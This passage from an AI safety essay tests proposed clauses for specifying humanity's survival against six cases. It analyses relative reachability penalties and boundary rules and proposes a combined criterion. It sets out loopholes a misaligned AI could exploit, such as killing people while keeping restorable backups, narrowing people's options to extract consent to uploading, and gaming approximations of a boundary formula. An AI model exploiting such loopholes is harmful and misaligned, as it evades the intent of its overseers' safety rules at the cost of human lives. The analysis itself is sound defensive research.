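7. **No credit for restorability.** The possibility of restoring someone later does not count towards their existing now.

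The clauses face six test cases:

- **Genome vault:** the AI kills everyone and keeps their genomes.
- **Scan and storage:** it destructively scans everyone and never runs the scans.
- **Emulation without consent:** it destructively scans everyone and immediately starts an emulation of each person.
- **Voluntary uploading:** over a century, all adults freely choose to have artificial neurons gradually replace their own, and children make the same choice when they grow up.
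- **Replacement population:** the AI kills everyone and grows a new population from stored embryos 20 years later.
- **Surgical patient:** surgeons cool a patient to about 20 °C, stop the circulation for half an hour to repair the aorta, and restart it. The patient's brain shows no electrical activity during the operation.

A good criterion should count voluntary uploading and the surgical patient as survival and reject the other four cases. An animalist would dispute the answer on uploading, but that answer rests on respect for people's choices about their own lives and doesn't depend on which theory of identity is right. The table shows the effect of adding each clause alone to a criterion that otherwise accepts any substitute and checks only whether humanity exists when the AI makes its report.

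| Clause | Genome vault | Scan and storage | Emulation without consent | Voluntary uploading | Replacement population | Surgical patient | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired answer | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 6 |
| Living biology | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Each person | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | 3 |
| No gap | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
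| Descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Active existence | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Consent | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| No credit for restorability | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |

*"Yes" means that the case counts as survival.*

The living biology clause, which is also Sienicki and Sienicki's test, rules out every stored copy and emulation. It doesn't specify which humans must be alive, so the replacement population satisfies it. It also wrongly forbids voluntary uploading, and it leaves unclear when someone with a partly artificial brain stops being a living organism of our species.

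Only the clause protecting each person directly forbids killing. Its answer is unclear in three cases, all of which depend on what counts as killing. An AI that accepted pattern identity could claim it had moved its victims rather than killed them. The clause would also let an AI end humanity peacefully by preventing births, and it could wrongly stop a hospital AI from giving the last ventilator to the patient most likely to recover.

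The no-gap clause gives the most right answers, but only because the AI in the replacement case waits 20 years. An AI that grew the new population first and then killed the old one would satisfy it. If *N* were one billion, the clause would also allow the AI to kill 7.2 billion of today's 8.2 billion people immediately. If people freely let the population shrink below *N*, that would count as a failure, which might give the AI a reason to force people to have children.

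A descent requirement excludes none of the six cases, because scans, genomes and embryos all come from people who were alive. It does exclude invented people, such as a facsimile of humanity or a simulation not based on anyone in particular. A narrower version could require a parent to be alive at the birth. That would exclude the replacement population, but it would also wrongly exclude a child born from a frozen embryo after both parents had died.

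The clauses that require active existence and give no credit for restorability both rule out stored files, but they also wrongly exclude the surgical patient. During the operation, the patient isn't thinking, and the main reason to regard them as alive is that the surgeons can restart their circulation. The clauses need an exception for a pause that is for the patient's benefit, has a set end time, and can be reversed by a method that already works. In the storage case, a brain scan meets none of these conditions. Better technology could supply a working method of revival, which the Red List already requires for stored seeds, but the storage would still have no end date and would still be for the AI's benefit.

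The consent clause forbids the AI to upload people against their will but still allows it to shoot them, because shooting someone doesn't move their mind to another substrate. It would also wrongly forbid scanning an unconscious, dying person who would have wanted to be uploaded but had left no instructions.

### Why a reversibility rule fails

A designer might hope to avoid defining humans at all by penalising the AI for changes that it could not undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a penalty of this kind at DeepMind. They define how reachable state *y* is from state *x* as:

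*R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve*

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If no policy can reach *y*, *R* is 0. With no discount, *γ* is 1 and *R* is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*.

The relative reachability penalty compares the current state, *x*, with a baseline state, *b*, such as the one that would exist if the AI had done nothing:

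*d(x; b) = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)*

At each step, the AI receives its usual reward minus *βd*, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The average matters because a simpler penalty, based only on whether the AI can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after one irreversible change. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent under the simpler penalty receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the AI had already killed one person irreversibly, killing everyone else would not increase the simpler penalty, but it would increase the relative reachability penalty.

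Relative reachability still fails if the AI has a restorable backup. Suppose an AI kills everyone and could restore them in ten years, or 3,650 steps at one step per day. For simplicity, suppose also that the baseline is the state in which everyone is alive, and that the penalty depends only on how reachable that state is. Its reachability from the baseline is 1, so the penalty is 1 − *γ*³⁶⁵⁰.

| Daily discount factor | Reachability of the state with everyone alive | Penalty with a restorable backup | Penalty with no backup |
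|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A daily factor of 0.999 is a discount of about 31% a year, which is very steep. At 0.99999, the discount is about 0.4% a year, and the backup removes 96% of the penalty for killing everyone. Even if restoration took 190 years, the AI would receive only half the full penalty. With no discount, it receives no penalty, however long restoration takes. Faster technology would also reduce the penalty. If everyone were restored within 30 days, it would fall to 0.03 even at a daily factor of 0.999.

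The AI also doesn't have to restore anybody. *R* assumes the best possible policy for reaching a state, so it measures whether the AI could bring people back, not whether it will. An AI that intends to leave the archive closed forever receives the same small penalty as one that has already scheduled the revival. Krakovna and colleagues also note that reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for any reward the agent would lose on the way. An AI could therefore count people as restorable even if restoring them would use far more resources than it would ever give up.

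Designers could base the penalty on the policy that the AI will actually follow instead of the best possible policy. An AI that never intended to open the archive would then receive the full penalty if it predicted its own behaviour honestly. But for an AI that restored everyone after ten years, the penalty would still be only 0.04 at the patient rate. Penalising changes in how much reward the AI could obtain, which Krakovna and colleagues also test, has a similar result, because a reward for each day on which everyone is alive would lose only about 4% of its discounted value.

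More fundamentally, reachability compares states of the world and ignores how they came about. If everyone died and the AI built exact replicas of them, it would have returned the world to its original state. Under this penalty, a perfect copy is therefore as good as the original. A continuity clause has to apply to the whole sequence of events, because the final state may look the same whether people lived through the ten years or died at the start and were replaced.

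Using the world on the day the AI started as the baseline creates another problem. Ordinary deaths from old age gradually make that world unreachable, and the AI can avoid the penalty by scanning everyone as a precaution. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been irreversible.

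Using inaction as the baseline avoids that interference, but it can leave people who depend on the AI unprotected. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing would always cause a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car because the coffee would have spilled anyway. Similarly, if an AI ran a shelter's air supply, its inaction would kill the people inside, so it might receive no penalty for killing them another way.

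Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests in very small grid worlds and do not claim to have solved the problem completely, but relative reachability did fix the faults they were looking for. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With inaction as the baseline and a discount, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, so it broke as it would have if the agent had done nothing. The version with no discount, which penalised only losses of reachability, left the vase off the belt, because moving it was reversible and carried no penalty. But a measure that ignores reversible changes would also let an AI kill people without a penalty if it could restore them.

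The agents in the experiments began by assuming that they could not move between any two states, and revised this only after making the relevant moves themselves. This offers some protection, because an AI that learned this way would treat death as irreversible until it had seen somebody restored. But a more capable AI would probably use its knowledge of the world to predict whether a revival would work, and could then rely on a method that nobody had tried.

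### Consent to uploading

If only living organisms count, an AI would have to refuse to upload people like Hayworth, who hopes to become an emulation, and Moravec's patient could never press the surgeon's button. If consent is enough, the AI can upload anyone whose consent it gets, and it has a strong reason to seek that consent if uploading people saves resources.

The AI may not need to lie to get people to agree to uploading. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines it manoeuvring people into a choice between dying, living at some modest standard, and being uploaded to a life a thousand times better. Most people might choose uploading, but the commenter calls this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The AI would have made the alternatives worse and then offered uploading as a way out. Greenblatt replies that a rule against uploading people who consider it death, unless there are no better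 options, seems fairly natural and would use few extra resources. That exception is dangerous if the AI controls which options people have.

The AI could also predict consent instead of asking for it. Greenblatt finds it "kinda messy" to classify an upload that the person did not agree to but would accept after some reflection, especially if the AI went ahead because it knew this. The AI would have to decide how long the person reflects and which arguments and facts they hear, and a well-chosen sequence of arguments might persuade almost anyone to accept. Even if its predictions were honest, an AI that uploaded all 8.2 billion people and was wrong about 1% of them would have killed 82 million people by Greenblatt's definition.

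Asking people afterwards doesn't help much. An emulation would probably approve of the procedure even if the original had died, so we can't tell from its answer whether the AI killed anyone. Asking afterwards is also too late for people who would have refused. Another commenter on the post expects many people to find uploading more frightening than death, particularly religious people who hope their souls will continue.

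A consent clause must therefore require people to consent in advance and in person, to other humans whom the AI does not control. They must be able to refuse and go on living as well as before. Predicted consent doesn't count, and neither does approval from a copy. Gradual replacement makes it easier to respect a change of mind, because the patient can stop partway through, whereas nobody can withdraw from a destructive scan once it has begun.

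Removing the AI's reward for persuading people to upload would also help. If the land and energy freed by an upload stay with the remaining humans, or support the uploaded person, the AI gains no resources from an extra volunteer. It could still have other motives, such as wanting people it can pause, so humans would also have to control the hardware that runs the emulations.

### Protecting the boundaries of existing people

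Two researchers have proposed rules that avoid much of the argument about what counts as human. In a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2022, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the research agenda on prepotent AI, argued that the boundaries of living systems should be central to thinking about safety. A cell has a membrane and a person has skin, and each has some control over what passes through. The AI researcher David Dalrymple has suggested that formal rules against violating such boundaries could form part of a safety specification. An AI would have to prove that a plan met the specification before anyone let it act.

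Critch describes boundaries using information. In a simplified form, the breach of a person's boundary at time *t* is:

*I(inside at t + 1; outside at t | inside and boundary at t)*

This measures how much the outside world helps predict what happens next inside the person, given the present state of the inside and the boundary. The value is zero if the boundary includes the person's senses and everything that affects the person passes through them. A machine that slices the brain acts on it directly, so the value is high.

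Such a rule could give the desired answer in all six cases. Killing people and keeping copies of them in a vault, scanning them, or removing them to make way for a new population would breach their boundaries. The surgical patient and the volunteers for uploading have consented, so intervening would not breach theirs. The AI doesn't need a theory of identity to apply the rule, because it protects people who already exist, regardless of which later beings count as the same people. A stored copy would not help the AI satisfy the rule, because it does not undo the breach.

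However, the rule depends on consent as much as the consent clause does. It may even be weaker against persuasion, because words reach the brain through the ears and don't count as a breach under the formula, however manipulative they are. Nobody could calculate the formula for a whole human brain, so an AI would need approximations, which it might also exploit. The rule would also have to protect the air, food and warmth that people need from outside their boundaries. Otherwise, an AI could block the sunlight and let everyone freeze without acting directly on anyone's insides.

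Boundary rules also don't require humanity to continue. If the last few people died of old age, the AI would have no boundaries left to respect and would have broken no rule. Boundary rules are better suited to protecting people now alive than to serving as the whole criterion.

### A combination that passes all six cases

The best combination starts with the clause protecting each person and uses the others to define its terms:

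- The AI must not kill anyone or take away what anyone needs to stay alive.
- Destroying a person's brain, or stopping it from working, counts as killing them even if a copy exists.
- Doctors may pause a patient's brain for the patient's benefit if they have a method of restarting it that already works and a set time for doing so.
- A person may choose gradual uploading under the strict conditions for consent, and the emulation must keep running as the person wishes.
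- At least *N* people must be living at every moment, unless people freely choose to have fewer children. Only people now alive and their descendants by birth count, including those who have validly chosen uploading, and nobody counts more than once.
- The possibility of restoring someone counts for nothing.

The AI fails in the vault, storage and replacement cases because it kills people, and in the emulation case because it destroys their brains without consent. The surgical patient and the voluntary uploaders fall under the two exceptions. The AI also fails if it grows a new population before killing the old one, or if it prevents births until humanity dies out. Running a thousand copies of one volunteer doesn't help it reach *N*.

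This wording allows the AI to back up living people, and there may be good reasons to do so. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and the AI could save only brain scans, it could still save the scans. It would have to report that it had failed to keep humanity alive and had preserved some records, which would be accurate as long as nobody had revived the people.

The combination has drawbacks. It forbids uploading a child or an unconscious patient, even if emulation would be their only way to survive. A strict ban on killing also gives the AI too little guidance when it cannot save everyone, as in the case of the last ventilator, so people would have to write separate rules for triage. And a minimum of *N* doesn't set any standard for how people live, so the criterion would also need something like the self-sustaining population rule for salmon.

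The most serious remaining weakness is the exception for voluntary uploading, which depends on humans recognising pressure from an AI that may be far better at persuasion than they are. Leaving the exception out would remove this weakness and still give the right answer in five of the six cases. Nobody would lose anything for now, because nobody can yet upload a person gradually or show that an emulation is conscious. People could add the exception later if the AI had no power to change the rule itself, but they could not undo a mistaken upload of everyone. The omission would disadvantage people who were dying when the technology arrived, because they might not live until others agreed on the change.
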